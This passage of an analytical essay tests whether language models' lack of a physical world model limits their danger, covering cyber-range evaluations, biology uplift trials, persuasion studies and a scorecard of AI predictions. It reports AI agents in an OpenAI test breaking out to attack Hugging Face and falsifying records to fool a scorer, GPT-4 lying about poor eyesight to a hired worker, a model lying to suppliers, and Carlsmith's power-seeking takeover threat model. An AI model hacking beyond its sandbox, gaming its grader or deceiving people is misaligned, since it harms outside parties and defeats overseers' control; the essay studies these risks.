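new ones on average, and the tenth generation has about 6,300 members. Nothing in the program needs to represent what a computer is, or what will happen to it. In November 1988 the graduate student Robert Morris released a program of this general type on the early internet. It could check whether a machine already had a copy, but was set to install another one anyway one time in seven. The copies piled up and made thousands of computers unusable, evidently because Morris had misjudged how fast it would spread.

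That spread ended when people found and closed the flaws the program used, since it had no way of finding new ones. Lacking foresight does limit harm, but this isn't very reassuring, because things without foresight, including biological viruses, can do a great deal of damage before people react.

A third kind of harm comes from agents that act without knowing what their actions will do, which LeCun himself has called dangerous. If one command in a million does irreparable damage, and 10,000 agents each issue 1,000 commands a day, they will cause ten such accidents a day on average. Better prediction would reduce that number, so for this kind of harm the relationship is the opposite of the one in premise 3. People can still cut off an agent's access once they notice the damage, and an agent that can't foresee this won't try to prevent it.

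### Planning to gain power

The case for Premise 3 is strongest for the gravest risks, those in which AI systems take control from people and keep it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the conditions for this, concentrating on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that give power in today's world, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. They use models of the world to make and carry out plans. They also have what he calls strategic awareness, which means those models represent with reasonable accuracy what a system would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

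These conditions are reasonable because people who notice a system gaining power will try to stop it, and will change their methods if the first attempt fails. A worm can't cope with this. A system that survives it has to anticipate what people will do, and probably has to hide its intentions until they can no longer stop it, which is very different from trial and error. Strategic awareness also explains why a system would seek power. A system with some other aim has reason to avoid being switched off only if it can work out that being switched off would defeat that aim.

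The last step is open to doubt. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to reward, so a system that did better whenever it obtained more computing time or wider permissions might acquire a habit of seeking them without representing why they help. But such a habit would be easy to notice, and people could remove it more easily than they could stop a system that predicted their attempts to stop it.

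Carlsmith therefore accepts something close to premises 2 and 3 for the risks that concern him. Because his definition includes planning with a world model, his disagreement with the reassuring sceptics must be about premises 1 and 4, that is, whether language-model agents have such models or will acquire them.

Richens and colleagues offer a further reason to expect limits. No agent can be sure of achieving long-term goals where nobody can learn to predict the world far ahead, and it can learn only as fast as events unfold. Politics and war are largely this unpredictable. But people face the same uncertainty, so a system in conflict with them needs to predict only somewhat better than they do. It would mostly have to predict how people, institutions and computers respond, and it could do that well while knowing little about how objects fall or break.

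## Which dangerous capabilities need a model of the physical world?

Someone who breaks into a computer network has to predict how software will respond, and a fraudster has to predict how a victim will. Neither needs physical knowledge such as how hard to grip a glass. Making a biological weapon is different because somebody has to do skilled work in a laboratory. A system that knows little about physical objects could therefore be dangerous in some domains and nearly harmless in others.

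### Attacking a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

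Early in May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests in which GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the gap between 3 and 6 could be due to chance. The newer Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a second range that involves operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

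LeCun's formula for compounding errors gives a rough estimate of how reliable an agent must be to do this. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that finished 6 attempts in 10 would have to get past each step 98.4 per cent of the time, since 0.984³² ≈ 0.6. Its individual commands can fail more often than that, because it can read an error message and try again.

The ranges are easier than real networks because the agent starts with access, no one actively defends the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. This matters for premise 2, because "robust" there refers to obstacles such as a defender who changes passwords or disconnects machines during an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, covers a later model and concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful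 risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Attempts are also cheap. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a full-length range test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model that performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones". An attacker with a list of poorly defended companies could afford many failed attempts.

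### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. Each agent's task was to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

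METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents then found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and agents with little of their budget left passed their notes to others that could continue. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the rest useful information. By the end, according to OpenAI, the agents had run code on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

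OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

The incident is the clearest evidence so far that language-model agents can pursue an aim for days and get past real obstacles in systems that nobody had set up as a puzzle for them. But the agents worked as a group, and METR doubts that a single agent of similar ability could have reached some of the milestones, even with much more time.

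The agents also badly misunderstood their situation. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret strings. But they believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings. A false belief about the environment thus gave the agents their main reason to attack, whereas Premise 3 treats poor foresight as a protection.

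OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives", but METR's account differs. The agents got into Hugging Face to find a general way to fool the scorer, and they never found one in the period METR studied.

The agents showed little foresight about people. In the cases METR saw, agents that tried to falsify their records aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, one thought an overloaded server had caused the error and decided to wait. This behaviour falls well short of the strategic awareness that Carlsmith describes. But people were slow too. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' part in the attack until 20 July.

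METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe those systems as often unreliable. OpenAI also reports that the instructions and software used in its products can make such break-ins over 100 times less likely in the same test. These measures affect what the agents are inclined to do, but the agents are still able to break in.

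### Persuading strangers

Persuasion depends on how people respond to words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In the studies of attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

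| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had paid preparation time and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

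AI also raised more money in a separate experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from volume, so this is weaker evidence that models can predict people than it first appears. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. How much people changed their views was closely related to the number of checkable claims in the conversation, accurate or not. A system that knows a great deal and writes quickly can evidently persuade people without a detailed model of the person it is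 talking to.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for fraud than for politics, because a fraudster needs a victim to believe something only until the money has gone. The participants were also paid to talk with a stranger, typically for 14 minutes.

### Judging what people know and want

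Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In a typical test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but has never seen inside the bag, and the test-taker must say what she thinks it contains. In experiments first reported in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

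In the same year, Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed that such success could be fragile. When he made the bag in the story transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam thought it held chocolate. He argued that failures like this should count for more than a good average, because a system that tracked what Sam can see would not fail this way. One could make the same argument about the taxi networks that failed after a single detour.

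GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and in 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, hints and irony. It did worse at recognising social blunders, apparently because it avoided committing to an answer. Like the agents in Task2Quiz, models tested on SimpleToM, also in 2024, often failed to use knowledge they had. They could usually say that a shopper didn't know the crisps in her sealed can were mouldy, but they often predicted that she would report the mould instead of paying. None of these results covers the models of 2026.

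Some trials test how well an agent can predict people with their own interests by having it run a business. In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff talked it into giving discounts and even free goods. It offered employees 25 per cent off, although nearly all its customers were employees. When somebody pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts but resumed them within days. It also turned down a customer's offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15.

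Newer models and better tools later made Anthropic's shop mostly profitable. But in December 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a similar machine in its newsroom, where journalists used forged board documents, among other tricks, to get nearly everything for free. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt. In early 2026, by contrast, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers in a simulated version of the business and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. The customers and suppliers were simulated too, so the result shows a willingness to deceive more than skill at deceiving people.

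Losing a shop's money and out-arguing a champion debater are compatible results because the office customers were trying to trick the AI, while the participants in the persuasion study were not. If a system acted against people's interests, most of the people it dealt with would be trying to trick it once they noticed.

### Novices in a laboratory

If language models lack a model of the physical world, that should protect people most in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together represented the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models didn't have the filters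 that normally block dangerous questions.

Of the participants with language models, 5.2 per cent (4 of 77) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (5 of 76) of those without. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, since Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

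Language models helped novices far more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to the models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because videos can show details that written instructions leave out.

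Manual skill was one obstacle, but the models also made mistakes about symbols and facts. In one task, they often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials. Better models could avoid these mistakes without learning anything about handling equipment. The participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by October 2026. The low completion rate is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do now.

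### LeCun's exception for code and mathematics

LeCun intends his exception for coding and mathematics to be narrow. He thinks reasoning in those fields is largely symbol manipulation. He also told Gamble that language models are completely incapable of predicting the consequences of their actions and will never manage everyday planning.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. An attack on a network consists of actions in software, each chosen for what it makes possible next. If the exception covers only writing code on request, it doesn't explain how agents complete 32 dependent steps. If it also covers acting in software, models can plan in at least one domain where they can do serious harm.

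That domain is large because many valuable things consist of symbols. A bank balance is an entry in a database, so someone who changes the entry changes the balance without having to predict any physical process. The same is true of access permissions, medical records and much of what a company owns.

LeCun's company is aiming at factories, power grids and other physical systems, where, as Gamble puts it, text is often an interface around the work. An agent needs a good model of the chemistry to run a chemical plant well through that interface, but it may need only access to the controls, or less, to stop the plant. In May 2021, criminals caused the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, without needing to know how fuel flows through a pipe. They locked the company's business computers, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Petrol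 stations across several states ran dry.

### Factories, laboratories and hired hands

A sceptic can reply that Colonial restarted its pipeline within a week. People restore databases from backups and replace stolen money. The worst harms are harder to cause with symbols alone. Anyone who wants to start a pandemic needs a laboratory. A system that removed people from power would also have to run power stations and chip factories to supply its own computers with electricity and spare parts. Robots still can't do most of that work, because even the best controllers handle unfamiliar objects clumsily.

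This reply is strong but incomplete, because a system that can write messages and spend money can get people to do physical tasks for it, as managers do. In Anthropic's shop, people restocked the shelves when Claude asked them to. In tests before its release in 2023, GPT-4, with some help from the researchers, got an online worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight.

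Workers can contribute to a project without knowing what it is for. Most of the more than 100,000 people employed by the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build the first atomic bombs. But the scientists in charge did know, and they could inspect the work in person. A language model that directs a laboratory by message depends on its helpers' reports, so it may not be able to tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because someone carried it out carelessly.

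Willing helpers can also fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and members who were prepared to kill, yet its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. It later killed people with nerve gas. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial were also willing and well equipped, and very few of them finished. Hiring experts avoids this problem because they bring their own model of the physical world, but they are also the people most likely to recognise a dangerous order.

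Secrecy gets harder as the number of helpers grows. If each of *n* helpers independently has a chance *q* of becoming suspicious and alerting the authorities, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 1 per cent, the chance that no helper reports the plan is 37 per cent for 100 helpers and less than 1 per cent for 500. LeCun's formula suits this case better than it suits generated text, because a report to the police is hard to take back. Helpers who see only a harmless fragment of the work will have a much lower *q*, so a plan that needs one delivery and two routine laboratory orders may well go unnoticed, but that is far less likely for a plan that needs people to run factories for years against their own interests.

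Deception is unnecessary when the people giving the orders already want to cause harm. A government or a well-funded group with its own laboratories can supply the physical experience itself, and needs a language model only for what it lacks, such as specialist knowledge or software skills. For a lone novice, getting the materials may be as hard as the manual work. Hong and colleagues' trial did not test whether a supplier would have refused to sell materials to the participants, because the laboratory stocked everything they needed.

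## How have predictions based on the argument turned out?

Since 2022 sceptics have drawn definite predictions from the argument, and several have now come due. Critics of the argument have made predictions too. Four questions decide the score in each case:

- What did the person say, and when?
- Does the argument imply it? Someone can be wrong about cars without being wrong about world models.
- What would count as failure? One success refutes a "never", but no date can confirm it.
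- Did the prediction allow images, tools or further training? If it concerned text alone, a success by a model that also learned from images doesn't refute it.

In the table below, "open" means the deadline has not passed, "untested" means nobody has built the system in question, and "standing" means the claim has no deadline and nothing has contradicted it so far.

### Twelve predictions

LeCun made his best-known prediction in 2022, in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He argued that a model trained purely on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. In an essay of the same year, he and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Marcus quotes the passage in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?* and calls the case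 strong. At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said of current generative systems that "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the central component. AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) reports that he expected a new design to emerge within three to five years.

Marcus has put money on his views. He and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks that AI would have to master by 2029, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a second bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

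A third wager followed a June 2022 blog post in which Scott Alexander wrote that "a few months of future research" would probably fix the mistakes image generators made with complicated prompts. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, and the two bet $100 on how good the technology would be in three years.

| Prediction | Link to the argument | Additions allowed | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
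| LeCun, 2022: no text-trained model will learn that an object moves with the table under it | Follows from premise 1 | None | Failed |
| Browning and LeCun, 2022: training on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | Follows from premise 1 | None | Untested |
| Vitor, 2022: image models will not get three of five complicated scenes right by June 2025 | Vitor blamed a missing world model | Any | Failed |
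| Marcus, 2022: scaling up training data alone will not solve hallucination and reasoning | Follows from premise 1 | None | Standing |
| Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022: AI will not master three of five tasks by the end of 2029 | Partial | Any | Open |
| Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024: autoregressive language models cannot plan by themselves | Partial | No outside planner | Failed, if further training counts |
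| LeCun, 2025: within about five years, nobody sensible will build AI systems around language models | Needs premise 4 | Any | Open |
| LeCun, 2022 to 2026: AI cannot learn to drive in 20 hours or clear a dinner table | Needs premise 4 | Any | Standing |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Contradicts LeCun on driving | Any | Failed |
| Alexander, 2020: models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022 | None, a forecast of size | – | Failed |
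| Alexander, 2022: a few months of research will fix most image mistakes | Denies that a world model is missing | Any | Failed |
| Brundage, 2024: AI will master eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Contradicts premise 4 | Any, at modest cost | Open |

Each side made three of the six failed predictions. The critics were mostly wrong about timing, whereas the sceptics were wrong about whether something could be done at all. This tally depends on which predictions people remember, so the individual cases are more informative.

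### The object on the table

Today's leading models have learned from images as well as text, so older models are better evidence of what text alone can teach. In June 2022 Alexander, in *My Bet*, tried a recent version of GPT-3 on questions that earlier models had failed. One concerned a dining table too wide for a doorway. The original GPT-3 had suggested sawing the door in half, but the newer version, which had not been trained on images, suggested removing the table's legs. When ChatGPT appeared that November, also without any training on images, users reported that it could answer LeCun's question.

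People write constantly about plates on trays and passengers on trains, and a network that predicts such passages well has to learn that things move with whatever carries them. LeCun could reply that the interview had by then become a text that explains the fact, but a network didn't need such an explanation. He was probably right that hardly anyone states the rule, but he was wrong to infer that nobody could learn it from text.

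The prediction covers only the simplest part of the physics. A model can predict that a cup moves with a table without being able to estimate how hard a push would tip the cup over.

### A bet about a fox in lipstick

Vitor's prediction is most clearly connected to the argument. He wrote that image generators could not understand prompts in ways that require "an actual internal world model", and he thought fixing this would be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. His bet with Alexander also had unusually precise terms. The best image model of June 2025 would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail.

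Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the history:

| Date | Model | Prompts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 |

In September 2022 he claimed victory, counting three prompts as correct, but withdrew the claim after professional data labellers judged only one correct. He had also guessed that DALL-E 3 would be a bigger but otherwise similar model and would solve all of these problems, but it solved only two. ChatGPT 4o solved all five, but it differed from the DALL-E models in more than size. They used diffusion, while 4o generates images with an autoregressive model, the design that LeCun had called doomed.

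Vitor conceded, but according to Alexander's *Open Thread 390*, he complained that the terms had shifted slightly. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the specifics but denies that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes in terms of their parts. He also suspected that the prompts, public for three years, might have got into the training data. Alexander answered that 4o handles new prompts of similar difficulty. But 4o still failed on a more elaborate scene, with a newspaper headline, a basketball and a raven holding a key. Marcus's general point therefore stands, but Vitor's holds only if 4o had reached human-level intelligence.

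### Claims that exclude additions

Marcus's claim about scaling is the hardest to assess. In a discussion on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Marcus summarised his main 2022 position as "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning", and said it still seemed true. A reader replied that current models handle all the examples Marcus had used against GPT-2.

Both can be right. Models still invent facts, and although their reasoning has improved enormously, much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than from training the same kind of network on more text. The claim as worded therefore still holds, but it doesn't support premise 4, because it doesn't cover what a language model can do after other kinds of training.

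Kambhampati and colleagues were also right about GPT-4's ability to plan, but later models that had learned to reason at length outscored a leading conventional planner on competition puzzles. Kambhampati's group treats such models as a separate class. If we accept that distinction, the claim about autoregressive language models remains true, but it no longer covers the agents that people worry about.

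### Cars and kitchens

LeCun has used the same two examples for years: driving and household chores. In the 2022 interview he asked how most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours when a car can't learn to drive itself properly with millions of hours of simulated practice. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, which covers a March 2024 conversation, includes the driving example again, along with a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. In his April 2026 slides, LeCun returns to both, asking what has become of his domestic robot and his "Level-5" car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person could.

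These are complaints about the present more than forecasts, but they are still accurate. No company sells a Level-5 car. Household robots still need a human operator for most chores. Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and he was completely wrong.

The link to language models is weaker than it looks. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver in part of Phoenix since 2020, and now does so in several American cities. Its cars keep to areas the company has prepared, so they fall short of Level 5, and they had far more than 20 hours of practice. LeCun's examples therefore show that machines learn physical skills slowly. For an argument about danger, whether machines eventually learn a skill matters more than how quickly they learn it, since developers can copy a trained network to any number of machines.

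### The open wagers

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do four of them, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert, and four would be hard even for the best humans: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten, which would have to include at least two of the last four.

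Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds he breaks even only if his chance of winning is

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91 per cent.

Marcus and Brundage note that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not doubt on Marcus's part. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. But forecasters on the site also put a 96 per cent probability on AI achieving more than two of the tasks on Marcus's older list before 2030, which would make him wrong about that list.

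One of the ten tasks is to learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to this, although those games are much simpler than commercial ones. The bet leaves out physical tasks such as cooking, partly because progress in hardware is hard to predict. That was sensible for a wager, but it means the bet doesn't test the firmest prediction based on the world-model argument, which is about physical tasks.

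The deadline for LeCun's Davos forecast falls between January 2028 and January 2030. So far the trend is against him, since language models are central to nearly all commercial agents and to several leading robot controllers. People may still disagree about the result, for example over which component is central if developers attach a JEPA to a language model.

### How long a task agents can complete

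LeCun's argument about compounding errors implies that models should remain unable to complete long tasks, though none of the twelve predictions mentions task length. METR's measurements of models' 50 per cent horizons are the best check on this. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Sixteen hours is about 270 times GPT-4's figure, or eight doublings in roughly three years.

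METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview shows only that the model has reached the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and the GPT-5 figure predates it.

The time horizon is much shorter if the agent has to be reliable. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent reliability and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The 27-minute figure is the relevant one for an employer who needs a task done properly four times out of five, while the longer figure applies to an attacker who can tolerate failing half the time.

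Most of METR's tasks involve software, for which LeCun now makes an exception. The results are therefore strong evidence against his original formula but much weaker evidence against his present position.

Evidence from workplaces is more favourable to the sceptics. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam examines OpenAI's models' scores on real tasks from the company's own research and interprets them as flat through July 2026. But in September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" able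 to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

We would expect automation to be slow if agents often lose track of what their actions will do, but also if they were excellent programmers and companies still had to review the code, persuade customers and change how people work. The studies don't distinguish between these explanations.

### The untested claim about human-level intelligence

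Several of the sceptics' claims about particular tasks have proved wrong, but their claim about human-level intelligence has not. Fortune (2026) reports that leading figures in the field still disagreed sharply at Davos in January 2026 about how close current models were to it. Brown University quotes LeCun in April as saying that within five years, by 2031, "at the very best, we might be convinced that we're on a good path".

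Browning and LeCun's statement may never be tested, because it concerns systems trained on language alone, and companies no longer build their leading models that way. Even if no one ever refutes it, it would not show what an agent that has also learned from images and its own actions can do. AI systems could also be dangerous whether or not the statement is true, since a system can break into a company's servers without being able to fill a dishwasher.

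### A revised premise or new examples?

LeCun has changed his claims as well as his examples. In 2022 he said one of the three main challenges for machine learning was getting machines to reason in a way compatible with the usual method of training neural networks. In his 2026 slides he accepts that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In conversation with Gamble, he made an exception for coding and mathematics, which narrows premise 1. He may well be right to make that exception, but he made it after the models had succeeded, so their success in those two fields can't count as a confirmed prediction of his theory.

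In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, written more than three years after his 2019 criticisms, Marcus grants that developers have fixed many individual mistakes, but he still attributes the rest to "a lack of world models". He also complains that LeCun once dismissed this view and now repeats it without credit.

It can be reasonable to keep a premise even after the examples used to support it stop holding. Alexander, who opposes Marcus, concedes this, citing ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. A critic might point out that ELIZA greets you again if you say hello in the middle of a conversation. A programmer could fix that in an afternoon, but the critic would still be right that ELIZA understands nothing.

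### Can results refute the argument?

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander takes Marcus to mean that even a model that answered every reasoning question would be doing something like consulting a giant lookup table. If this reading is correct, no amount of good performance could refute premise 1. Alexander himself thinks people have world models only in a loose and messy sense.

But sceptics also cite bad behaviour as evidence for the premise, and they can't do both. Let *H* be the premise that the model has no world model, and *E* the event that it makes a foolish mistake on some test. The rules of probability require that

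P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*).

The probability before the test is an average of the two possible probabilities after it, so if a mistake would raise the probability, a correct answer must lower it.

It need not lower it by much. Suppose a sceptic expects the next model to fix any given mistake with a probability of 50 per cent, and a critic expects it with a probability of 90 per cent. Each mistake that the model fixes multiplies the odds in the critic's favour by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each that it repeats multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In one of Alexander's tests, the newer GPT-3 clearly fixed four of six old mistakes and clearly repeated one. He gave half a mark for the other. Leaving that one out, the odds change by a factor of

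1.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 2.1.

That shift is modest for a test that Alexander presents as part of a losing pattern for Marcus. It would be even smaller if the answers were not independent, and Alexander graded them himself. However, a single correct answer would have refuted a sceptic who had said "never" about any one of the four.

Experiments on a network's internal representations offer a more direct test. Researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board and its predictions changed to match, which refuted the claim that training on sequences can produce only surface statistics. Similar experiments on an agent's predictions about its environment could provide evidence for or against premise 1, regardless of the agent's benchmark score.

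A sceptic can still argue that a language model is only a lookup table, but that would no longer support the reassuring conclusion. A table that gave the right action in every situation, including ones its makers had never thought of, would pursue a goal as effectively as any planner. Premise 2 would therefore be false, even though premise 1 would still hold.
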